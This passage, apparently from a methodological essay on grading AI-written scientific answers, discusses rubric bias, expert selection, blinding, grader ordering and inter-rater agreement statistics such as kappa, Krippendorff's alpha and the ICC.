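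As a check, the contributors supplied their own papers or manuscripts for 33 of the tasks, and the grading agent scored these at 96.2% on average. The high average suggests that the rubrics contain few errors, but it is little evidence against bias, because the same physicist produced both the rubric and the paper. The reference manuscripts for three tasks still failed one of their own blockers. In another task, a report prepared for the benchmark scored 92% while the original paper scored 50%, so the rubric required things that the published research had not included.

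The contributors and an administrative team also read all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at one setting and found nine marked as failures that should have passed. Eight of these failed because of faults in the task, such as unclear instructions or too strict a tolerance. Correcting the nine raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

Neutrality matters less for FrontierPhysics than it would for a set of questions about superconductivity, because most FrontierPhysics tasks have numerical results to check. For a question without such results, the one-author method needs at least a second author who holds an opposing view.

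### Taking the list of positions from the literature

Researchers could decide which positions belong in the rubric by looking at what the whole field has published, rather than by asking a few specialists. A June 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues shows how this might work for superconductivity. A program found topics in the abstracts of roughly 18,000 papers, and specialists merged these topics into nine mechanisms. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each paper from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) for each mechanism, guided by about 25 examples that specialists had labeled. Some of the examples were decoys that supported no mechanism, so their correct scores were all zeros.

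A rubric writer could use the results to decide which positions an answer must cover. Each family of materials would need its own list, because the balance between positions differs and a combined list would mix up the arguments. The discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride strengthened the traditional explanation based on vibrations of the crystal, while the cuprates drew attention to magnetism and strong repulsion between electrons.

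Anyone who counts papers must also decide how much weight to give each one. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by the paper's citations and by a factor that favors newer research techniques. The factor is e^(−0.05 × age), with age in years, averaged over the techniques in the paper. A technique from 2006 gets 37% as much weight as a brand-new one, and a technique from 1956 gets 3%.

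Neutron scattering dates from around the middle of the last century, so this formula would give it almost no weight. Yet Cheng and colleagues describe it as one of the more discriminating methods, and it provides the strongest experimental support for the magnetic explanation. Support for charge waves in the cuprates rose after the reweighting. Cheng and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing role of charge waves in recent research, but the formula may have produced some of it. Physicists who favor the magnetic explanation would have good reason to object to a rubric based on the reweighted figures.

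Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the scores depended on details of the method. They reworded the instructions and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the model's output, and swapped in other models. The overall distribution of scores changed little, and swapping models changed it most. They conclude that the system extracts "reliable scientific knowledge".

In the sense of reliability defined earlier, this is partly right. *PReMISE* likewise counts stability under rewording as a form of reliability, and tests separately whether something can get a high score it doesn't deserve. For example, a model that treats any mention of a mechanism as support for it would give a high score for magnetism to an abstract reporting that magnetic fluctuations are too weak to bind electrons. Rewording the instructions would not help, and another model with the same tendency would make the same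 mistake. All five models in the comparison came from OpenAI, so they could easily share such tendencies.

The tests were also small, using 50 papers drawn at random. Only about 30% of the full collection had any score above zero, so a typical draw would include about 15 papers that support any mechanism, spread over nine mechanisms. Much of the stability would come from scores that stayed at zero. Distributions can also stay similar when individual papers' scores change, since two papers that swap scores leave the distribution unchanged.

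To find out whether the scores are correct, physicists from several camps would have to score a sample of the papers without seeing the model's results. Cheng and colleagues instead compare the broad patterns in the scores with established knowledge of the field, which would reveal large errors but not a moderate bias toward one mechanism.

### One answer, two graders

Suppose the question is "How strong is the case that a quantum critical point causes the odd metallic behavior of the cuprates?" A hypothetical answer makes these points:

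- In LSCO, resistance remains linear in temperature down to very low temperatures over a wide range of doping, even when a strong magnetic field has removed the superconductivity.
- In a related compound containing neodymium, the specific heat peaks at a doping near 0.23. Supporters of a critical point cite both findings.
- Skeptics reply that linear resistance over such a wide range suggests an extended phase instead of a single point.
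- The Lifshitz transition occurs at about the same doping and could also cause a peak, but the observed peak is too large for that.
- A critical point is therefore the likeliest cause, though linear resistance far from the critical doping would count against it.

The two measurements come from an answer by NotebookLM that Guo and colleagues printed. Here is how a supporter of the critical point and a skeptic might grade the answer with a six-item rubric, at one point per item:

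| Item | Supporter | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the linear resistance at low temperatures | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the specific heat peak, with material and doping | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the case for a critical point, with two measurements | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a rival explanation that specialists still defend, with a measurement | 1 | 1 |
| Considers another cause for a measurement and weighs it fairly | 1 | 0 |
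| Draws a conclusion no stronger than the evidence allows | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The graders agree on the facts and the coverage. On the fifth item, the supporter thinks the answer was right to dismiss the Lifshitz transition, while the skeptic wants more than one sentence on it. On the sixth, the skeptic points out that the answer has already reported linear resistance over a wide range of doping, which counts against its conclusion by its own test. The supporter takes "far from the critical doping" to mean outside that range. With a pass mark of 70%, as in FrontierScience, the answer passes with one grader and fails with the other. If it had used the same evidence to argue that a critical point was unlikely, the two totals might well have been reversed.

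More specific wording would help the graders agree. The fifth item could become "names another possible cause of the peak and gives a reason for or against it", and the sixth "explains how the wide range of linear resistance affects the answer's own conclusion". Both graders would then give a point for the fifth item and none for the sixth, because the answer reports the wide range and the skeptics' reply but never says whether the range extends far enough from the critical doping to count against its conclusion. Both totals would be five. But an answer can earn the new fifth point with any reason, even a bad one, so the graders would agree partly because they no longer have to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

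Researchers who want to keep that question can leave the original items in and report them separately. Both graders would give this answer four out of four for facts and coverage. For inference, the supporter would give it two out of two and the skeptic would give it zero.

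## Choosing the experts and keeping their grading blind

The supporter and the skeptic were equally qualified, yet one passed the answer and the other failed it. Graders on a real panel also differ in how much they know about the particular question, and degrees and job titles are a poor guide to that. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, measured expertise separately for each pairing of a reviewer with a grant proposal. They converted the proposal's summary and the reviewer's published abstracts into embeddings and measured their similarity. An endocrinologist would score 0.93 on a proposal about treating obese patients with pre-diabetes, 0.78 on one about colorectal cancer, and 0.41 on one about neurons. The researchers counted a reviewer as an expert on a proposal if the score was in the top quarter, about 0.83 or higher.

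Anyone recruiting graders for AI answers could make the same calculation, using the question in place of the proposal. A simpler option is to publish the graders' experience. *ReviewScore* (2025) lists each grader's number of publications, which averaged 3.93, and the relevance of the assigned papers to that grader's work, which averaged 4.06 out of 5. The paper calls these graders highly experienced, but readers can check that description against the figures and may think four publications too few.

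### What closeness buys and costs

Franzoni and colleagues studied 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research. For the funded projects, they compared reviewers' scores with what the projects had produced at least five years later. When an expert ranked a proposal one step lower on a five-step scale, the project got 63% fewer citations. The experts' low scores were usually right, but their highest scores were often much too high. Non-experts' scores did not significantly predict any outcome. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding, but their scores were no more predictive, so a panel should give more weight to expertise in the topic than to fame when choosing graders.

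The foundation's staff assigned proposals partly by expertise, so experts may have received the proposals whose success was easiest to predict. A registered trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, planned to remove this problem by assigning proposals at random. Close expertise also doesn't improve every kind of forecast. DellaVigna and Vivalt found in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) that academics predicted the results of social science experiments slightly better than others did, but expertise in the field made no difference. The more confident forecasters were less accurate.

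Experts may also favor their own field. The economist Danielle Li looked for both this bias and the benefits of expertise at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. Her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers nearly 100,000 applications and counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. In Li's model, a reviewer recommends an unrelated application if its expected quality is above *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. For a related application, the threshold drops to *U* − *B*, where *B* is the reviewer's personal benefit from seeing the work funded. The reviewer also has better information about a related application, which helps strong applications and hurts weak ones. Bias helps both, so the data can distinguish the two effects.

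Li found both bias and expertise. To separate the effect of closeness from that of quality, she compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of long-serving members, who have more influence. Each additional long-serving member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. But committees with close reviewers were also better at recognizing good work. Li estimated that ignoring these connections would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%, measured by later publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*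 (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3%.

In an experiment at a US medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own research. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues collected 150 short research proposals on endocrine-related disease and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to score them. About a third of the reviewers had published on the disease, and another third had no connection to it even through co-authors. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without seeing the applicants' names or other reviewers' scores.

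The researchers measured distance by comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. The most distant evaluators gave scores about 1.1 points higher than the closest, or 0.86 points after allowing for each evaluator's general strictness. Because the assignment was random, the difference comes from distance, not from the closest evaluators receiving worse proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws, while its attractions are obvious to everyone. Counting only the closest experts' scores would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking, on average.

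Highly novel proposals also scored lower. Among the 689 gradings of proposals from inside the university, the estimated gap between the least and most novel was 2.67 points, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of it. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, so they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are less promising.

The difference between the NIH and the medical school may come from what reviewers could see. NIH reviewers knew who had applied, and Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited them. The medical school's evaluators saw only the content. At the Danish foundation, where the criteria normally included the applicant's qualifications, experts were slightly more generous than non-experts. Reviewers may therefore favor familiar people more than familiar topics, though the three settings differ in other ways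 too. A panel grading anonymous AI answers is most like the medical school's, so the specialists closest to the topic will probably be the strictest.

Strictness does little harm when the same specialist grades every system's answer to a question, as in the cuprate study. It matters more when there is a fixed pass mark, such as the seven out of ten in FrontierScience, where a one-point difference between near and distant graders could decide whether many answers pass.

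### Specialists, other researchers and paid raters

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared experts' grading at two levels of familiarity with the topic. They hired five people with advanced degrees through the freelance site Upwork, at about $31 an hour, to judge AI-written reports that answered research questions in computer science. In the "near-expert" condition, four of them chose questions in or near their field from an existing list. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and graded the reports answering them.

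An automated grader agreed with the near-experts' preferences in 65.0% of comparisons and with the deep experts' in 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can stand in for a near-expert but not for a deep expert. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The study had only 60 near-expert comparisons and 75 deep-expert ones, so the 7.7-point difference has a standard error of about 8.4 points even if every comparison is independent. The questions and one of the six AI systems also differed between the two expert groups. On one of the narrower criteria, whether each paragraph was relevant to the question, the automated grader agreed more with the deep experts.

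Paid online raters are much easier to find than specialists. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had 72 raters with science or engineering degrees judge the originality of students' solutions to design problems. They screened out anyone who had a poor approval record, admitted using AI, gave every solution the same rating, or finished unusually fast or slowly. The remaining raters' scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.47 with scores engineers had given the solutions earlier, where 1 would be a perfect match. Noise lowered the correlation somewhat, because each rater's score was a single rating, while the engineers' scores combined at least three. Two small language models, given the same instructions and also compared on single ratings, reached 0.60 and 0.67.

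A recruitment site's label for expertise may be a poor guide to who is an expert. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants judged whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural. Online workers who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who declared none and 80.8% for local students with a background in the subject. The workers may have understood "English language" expertise to mean speaking it well. A short test on material from the field would have caught this.

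Untrained raters can also miss problems that are obvious to specialists. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), a study of replies to people with personal troubles, at least one online worker saw understanding or validation in 48% of the replies that experts typically judged dismissive. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. Judging empathy is very different from judging physics, but a scientific answer that is wrong but confident and well organized could mislead non-specialists in much the same way.

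Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) show in *The Alien Space of Science* what details a study should give about a paid panel. Their system suggests research ideas that fit the literature but that current researchers are unlikely to think of. AI agents then investigated the ideas and wrote reports, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check its verdicts, the team recruited 50 people online. Each had a graduate degree and either verified expertise in computer science or an advanced specialization in AI or a closely related field. Each participant compared one pair using the same criteria as the model, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

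The model agreed with 68% of the individual judgments, while two participants who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. No grader could have done much better than the model, because the participants disagreed so often. Five people can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and 58% agreement is possible only if 36 to 39 of the 50 votes were with the majority. Even a grader that always sided with the majority would therefore have matched only 72 to 78% of the votes.

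The evidence is weaker for Artiles and colleagues' suggestion that the model was closer to the experts than they were to one another. With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%. The screening was reasonable for the task, but it established only that participants knew the general field, not the topic of the particular reports.

### Hiding which system wrote the answer

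Graders can recognize a system from its phrasing and layout even without its name, as with NotebookLM in the cuprate study. Researchers therefore also have to remove telltale phrases and use the same format for all headings, citations and images.

That editing can affect the scores. Hwang and colleagues gave every report the same format so that no system would benefit from its style. The experts then consistently ranked reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automated grader did, and the researchers suspect that reformatting had spoiled the reports' intended presentation. Leaving Elicit out raised the correlation between the experts' and the automated grader's rankings of the systems from 0.40 to 0.70. Researchers could test whether the editing was responsible by giving a second group of graders the reports in their original layout.

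After graders have submitted their scores, researchers can also test the blinding by asking them to guess which system wrote each answer. With six systems, random guessing would be right about one time in six. If graders do much better than that, readers should treat the scores as only partly blind.

Experiments on labeling texts as human- or AI-written have found effects ranging from large to none. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose the passage that best imitated a literary style. They picked the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were accurate and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped them. But *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect on readers' ratings of short fiction. Average scores were 4.72 for stories labeled human, 4.52 for those labeled AI, and 4.37 for those with no label.

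Telling readers how a scientific text was written can even raise its scores. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated abstracts that people had written, that a model had written, or that people had written and a model had edited. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) notes that experts who knew which kind they were reading rated all three higher than experts who had to guess. Guessing may distract readers. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), readers who didn't know an abstract's origin speculated about it instead of evaluating the abstract's quality.

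If every answer comes from an AI system, researchers can tell the graders so and hide only which system wrote each answer. Graders then don't have to guess whether a human or a machine wrote an answer, and the disclosure doesn't favor any system. When a panel compares AI answers with human ones, researchers also need to hide which are which. They need to hide authorship from automated graders as well. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* describes an experiment in which telling a model that a research proposal was its own, or another model's, changed the ratings it gave.

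### Order, scores, length and time

Graders may favor whichever answer they read first, or become stricter as they tire. If one system's answers always come first, either tendency would affect its score. Artiles and colleagues randomized the order for their human participants and showed the automated grader each pair in both orders. A person would remember the first reading, so each human grader can see only one order. Randomizing is less likely to balance the order when there are few graders. If a coin toss sets the order separately for each of five people, there is a 37.5% chance that one report comes first at least four times. Alternating the order from one grader to the next guarantees a split of three to two.

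Researchers must also choose between scores and comparisons. A score depends on how strict the grader is. In the medical school experiment, differences between evaluators explained 19% of the variation in scores, compared with 26% for differences between proposals. Asking a grader which of two answers is better removes the effect of strictness, and the grader doesn't need to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. But a comparison picks a winner even when both answers are terrible.

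Knowing which report an expert prefers also doesn't tell researchers why. When Hwang and colleagues' near-experts ranked whole reports, their preferences matched the automated grader's scores for coverage only 25.0% of the time. When the same people rated coverage directly, the match rose to 58.3%. The automated coverage score had looked nearly worthless because the researchers were comparing it with a broader judgment. Asking experts to rate each criterion and then rank the reports, as this study did, provides both their overall preferences and their judgments on each criterion.

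Length can influence grades in either format. Each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion, and fluent prose can keep a reader from noticing a gap in the argument. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark counters padding by scoring the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. To test for length bias, researchers can cut the repetition from some answers without removing any content, then have different graders score the long and short versions. This is a better test than counting how often graders prefer the longer answer, because the longer answer may be better.

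Careful reading takes time. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also rated the criteria and checked citations. Ranking reports for 200 questions, with two experts on each, would have taken more than 300 hours and cost about $10,000 at the average rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists judged reviews of papers in their own fields, allowed at least a month for each paper. Laverghetta and colleagues' raters had only 30 minutes for 15 short solutions. Artiles and colleagues had ten people rate research ideas and disabled the rating button for the first 45 seconds. The delay stops people from clicking straight through, but it can't show that they have thought about the idea. The raters were also asked to summarize each idea briefly before rating it, which is harder to fake than waiting.

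### Why graders need some answers in common

With so much work to do, it is tempting to give each grader a separate share of the answers. Suppose two graders score six answers out of ten, and both of them score answers 3 and 4:

| Answer | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 7 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | – | 6 |
| 6 | – | 5 |

Grader A's scores for answers 1 and 2 average 7.5, while Grader B's scores for answers 5 and 6 average 5.5. Without the two answers they both graded, answers 1 and 2 would seem better than 5 and 6. But B scored both shared answers two points lower than A did. Adding two points to B's scores for answers 5 and 6 raises them to 8 and 7, the same scores A gave answers 1 and 2.

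In a common model, each score is the sum of the answer's quality, the grader's leniency, and noise. If the graders share no answers, nobody can separate quality from leniency. If grader A were two points more lenient and the answers A scored were two points worse, the scores would be exactly the same. Nor can anyone calculate inter-rater agreement or tell whether one grader scores differently from the rest.

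Real data require more shared answers than the two in the example. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of *σ*, the estimated difference in leniency between two graders who share *m* answers has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*m*). In the medical school experiment, the variation left after accounting for proposals and evaluators had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With that much noise, two shared answers give a standard error of 1.7 points, nearly as large as the difference in the example, while fifteen give a standard error of about 0.6 points.

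The medical school divided its 150 proposals into ten blocks of 15 and gave each block to about 14 evaluators. Evaluators in the same block scored the same proposals, so their strictness was easy to compare. Comparing proposals across blocks relied on random assignment to make the groups of evaluators about equally strict on average, which is reasonable with 14 people per group but would not be with two. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead had three of its 16 experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports, so agreement could be measured on every pair.

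In one study in *PaperCritic* (2026), three doctoral students scored the same comments from reviews of seven papers so that the researchers could measure agreement between people. In another, seven experts each compared two AI reviews of a single paper that they had chosen for its closeness to their own work. The experts were well matched to their papers, but nobody can tell whether a second expert would have preferred the same review. In *The Alien Space of Science*, five participants judged each pair of reports, but each of the 50 participants judged only one pair. The study can therefore measure disagreement about a pair, but not whether a particular participant tends to prefer, say, longer reports.

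If the experts can't all grade every answer, they can all grade a common set, mixed in with the rest so that they don't know which answers are shared. Difficult answers should get extra graders, and language models may help identify those answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labeling, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed with one another. The common set should still include some answers on which models agree, since models can make the same mistake.

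### When the model knows more than the grader

Franzoni and colleagues give an example of how a reviewer's knowledge limits what the reviewer can judge. Suppose applicants claim to use the best method for a difficult problem. A reviewer who doesn't know the method has to trust them. One who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it would work, but not whether it is better than the alternatives others have tried. Only someone who knows both can assess the whole claim.

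Even a specialist will often be at a disadvantage when grading an AI system that has read thousands of papers. In mathematics this need not matter, because a grader who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it. An argument about the cause of superconductivity is harder to check, but a grader can still look up whether a cited paper contains the claim, redo a calculation, or look for contradictions.

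Checking citations mostly takes careful reading. Hwang and colleagues asked their experts to pick five to eight central claims from each report and compare them with the evidence it cited. In a follow-up, people and the automated grader judged the same claims. They agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether individual citations were relevant. The automated grader was usually more lenient.

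A report can pass all of these checks and still leave out the most important experiment. Graders can't notice that it's missing if they have never heard of it. A list from specialists, like the cuprate panel's ten findings, helps them notice such omissions.

A critique from a second model may also help graders, because confirming a specific objection, such as "the cited experiment used a different material", is usually easier than finding it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists did this kind of checking when they judged individual criticisms that people and AI systems had made of a paper. But they were specialists, and a less expert grader may just believe the critique.

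Hwang and colleagues saw signs of this. Where an expert and the automated grader had disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, they went back and showed the expert the model's reasons. The experts insisted on their own answers about equally often in both conditions, 15 to 17% of the time. When they didn't insist, near-experts were more likely to switch to the model's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. The near-experts may have been right to switch, but there was no independent answer to check them against.

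Worked examples have not helped human graders much either. Laverghetta and colleagues showed about half of their raters three solutions, scored 1, 3 and 5, before grading began. These raters were not significantly more accurate than the others (correlations of 0.47 and 0.44). The same examples raised one language model's correlation from 0.60 to 0.74 and the other's from 0.67 to 0.76.

To test whether critiques make graders more accurate, researchers could plant known errors in answers that specialists have already approved, then give critiques to only some of the graders. Some of the critiques would have to be wrong, because otherwise a grader who believed every critique would get a perfect score.

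## Measuring how far the experts agree

When two or more experts grade the same answers, researchers can measure how closely the experts' scores match, though the cuprate study did not report this. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two graders gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the graders rarely agree on which answers are bad.

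Suppose two experts each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. They agree on 80 answers in both of these cases:

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only first expert passes | Only second expert passes | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Mostly good answers | 78 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.05 |

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa applies when two graders sort the same answers into categories that have no order, or into only two categories. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that the graders would reach if they gave out the same numbers of passes and fails at random:

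κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the mixed answers, each expert passes half, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. With the mostly good answers, each expert passes 88%, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.789. The experts' 80% agreement is barely higher than that, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789) = 0.05.

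In that second case, each expert failed 12 answers, but they agreed on only two of them. If the grading was meant to find bad answers, replacing one expert with the other would change 10 of the 12 answers on the list.

Even with 100 answers, kappa is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76 for the mixed answers and from about −0.17 to 0.27 for the mostly good ones.

Some researchers think kappa is too low when one category dominates. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, recommends alternatives, including one by the statistician Kilem Gwet. For two categories, Gwet estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. For the mostly good answers, this gives chance agreement of 0.21 and a coefficient of 0.75, compared with a kappa of 0.05. The coefficients differ because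 Gwet's formula counts most of the shared passes as real agreement, while kappa counts them as agreement that two generous graders would reach by chance.

Readers can judge how far the experts agree if researchers publish the four counts, or at least separate figures for passes and fails. Here, when one expert passed an answer, the other also passed it 89% of the time, but when one failed an answer, the other also failed it only 17% of the time. Similarly, reviewers in the German study agreed substantially about accepting papers but not about rejecting them.

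### Near misses and missing scores

On a scale with an order, such as the cuprate panel's 0, 1 and 2, a disagreement between 0 and 2 is worse than one between 1 and 2. Plain kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, usually the distance between the two scores or the square of that distance:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

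Suppose two pairs of graders score 100 answers, and every grader gives 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos. Each pair agrees on 68 answers, but one pair's disagreements are all by one step and the other's are all by two:

| | One step apart | Two steps apart | Plain kappa | Weighted by distance | Weighted by squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 32 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Second pair | 0 | 32 | 0.52 | 0.24 | −0.07 |

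By chance, the two scores would be one step apart on 48 answers and two steps apart on 18, for an average squared penalty of 0.48 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.20. The first pair's average is 0.32, and the second pair's is 1.28, slightly worse than chance. Researchers should choose the penalty before they see the scores, because the choice can greatly affect the result.

Krippendorff's alpha extends this idea to any number of graders and to incomplete data, such as a panel whose members each grade only some of the questions. The formula is

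α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average penalty between two scores for the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average penalty between any two scores in the whole data set. An answer with *m* scores has *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), so answers count in proportion to how many scores they have. An answer with only one score drops out.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and 12 items, where seven of the 48 possible scores are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the scores are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced quantities. Reports therefore need to include the version used. In another example, two observers agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095.

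Samples this small also leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha*, Krippendorff (2006) recommends estimating this uncertainty by bootstrapping. In the usual form of this method, a program draws answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

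The slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) give the usual benchmarks for alpha, which are at least 0.8 for reliable agreement and at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. These cutoffs are conventions, and a panel whose true alpha is 0.5 could easily get 0.7 on a sample of 20 answers.

### How much of the variation comes from the answers

For numerical scores such as totals out of ten, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

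ICC = *V*ₐ / (*V*ₐ + *V*₉ + *V*ₑ)

*V*ₐ is the variance between answers, *V*₉ the variance between graders' average strictness, and *V*ₑ everything left over.

Suppose grader B in the earlier example had scored each of the four answers two points lower than grader A, giving 6, 5, 4 and 5 where A gave 8, 7, 6 and 7. Then *V*ₐ is 0.67, *V*₉ is 2 and *V*ₑ is zero, so the ICC is 0.67/2.67 = 0.25. But the graders rank the answers identically, and leaving *V*₉ out of the formula gives an ICC of 1.

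The ICC that includes *V*₉ measures absolute agreement and is the right one when an answer has to reach a pass mark. The ICC without *V*₉ measures consistency and suits a study in which the same people grade every system. If different people graded each answer, researchers cannot separate *V*₉ from *V*ₑ, and a "one-way" ICC combines them.

The ICC also depends on which answers the graders saw. If *V*ₐ is 1 and the other variances add up to 2, the ICC is 0.33. If removing the weaker answers lowers *V*ₐ to 0.2, the ICC drops to 0.09, even though the graders are just as careful. Statisticians call this range restriction. It matters here because researchers often want to compare only the best models, whose answers may be of similar quality.

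*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of grant review, analyzed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. At one of them, the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average only 0.54 points from the application's mean on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four. Yet Dam also had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its scores covered such a narrow range, a problem known as range restriction.

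### How many graders to average

When researchers average several graders' scores, the differences between answers remain and the noise shrinks. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders:

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.34, three graders reach 1.02/1.68 = 0.61. Seven reach 0.78, so a panel needs eight to reach 0.80. The gains depend heavily on the starting point:

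| Reliability of one grader | 3 graders | 5 graders | 8 graders | 12 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that they share, as in the s-wave example.

Having eight experts grade each answer is worth the money when the grade on a single answer matters. For estimating an AI system's average score, grading more answers is usually better. If *r* is 0.34 and the budget allows 240 gradings, one grader on each of 240 answers gives an average with a standard error of 0.065, in units of the standard deviation of a single score. Three graders on each of 80 answers give 0.084, and eight on each of 30 give 0.119. However, estimating *r* requires several graders on some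 answers, and writing 240 good questions may cost more than grading the answers.

### How much scientists agree about papers and grants

Peer review is the largest record of scientists independently grading the same work without an answer key. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, the value in the example above. Larger studies tended to report lower reliability, and giving them more weight lowered the average to 0.23.

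In studies that reported Cohen's kappa, the average was 0.17, which means that reviewers got 17% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, they would agree on 58.5% of manuscripts. Bornmann and colleagues describe the average as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict, which is a common misreading of kappa.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent papers to two separate committees to see whether they would reach the same decision. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organizers did this in 2014 with about 170 of 1,678 submissions. In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees. These are the results, with kappa calculated from the two rates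 of disagreement:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

So about half of the list of accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because, in 50 cases, authors replied only to the committee that had given them the higher scores.

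The committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575 in 2021. If each average came from three reviewers, inverting the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.31, close to the journal figure.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Their decisions still matched for about 95% of papers, because both left most papers off, but kappa was only 0.08. A panel picking the few most promising of several hundred AI-generated ideas could have the same trouble.

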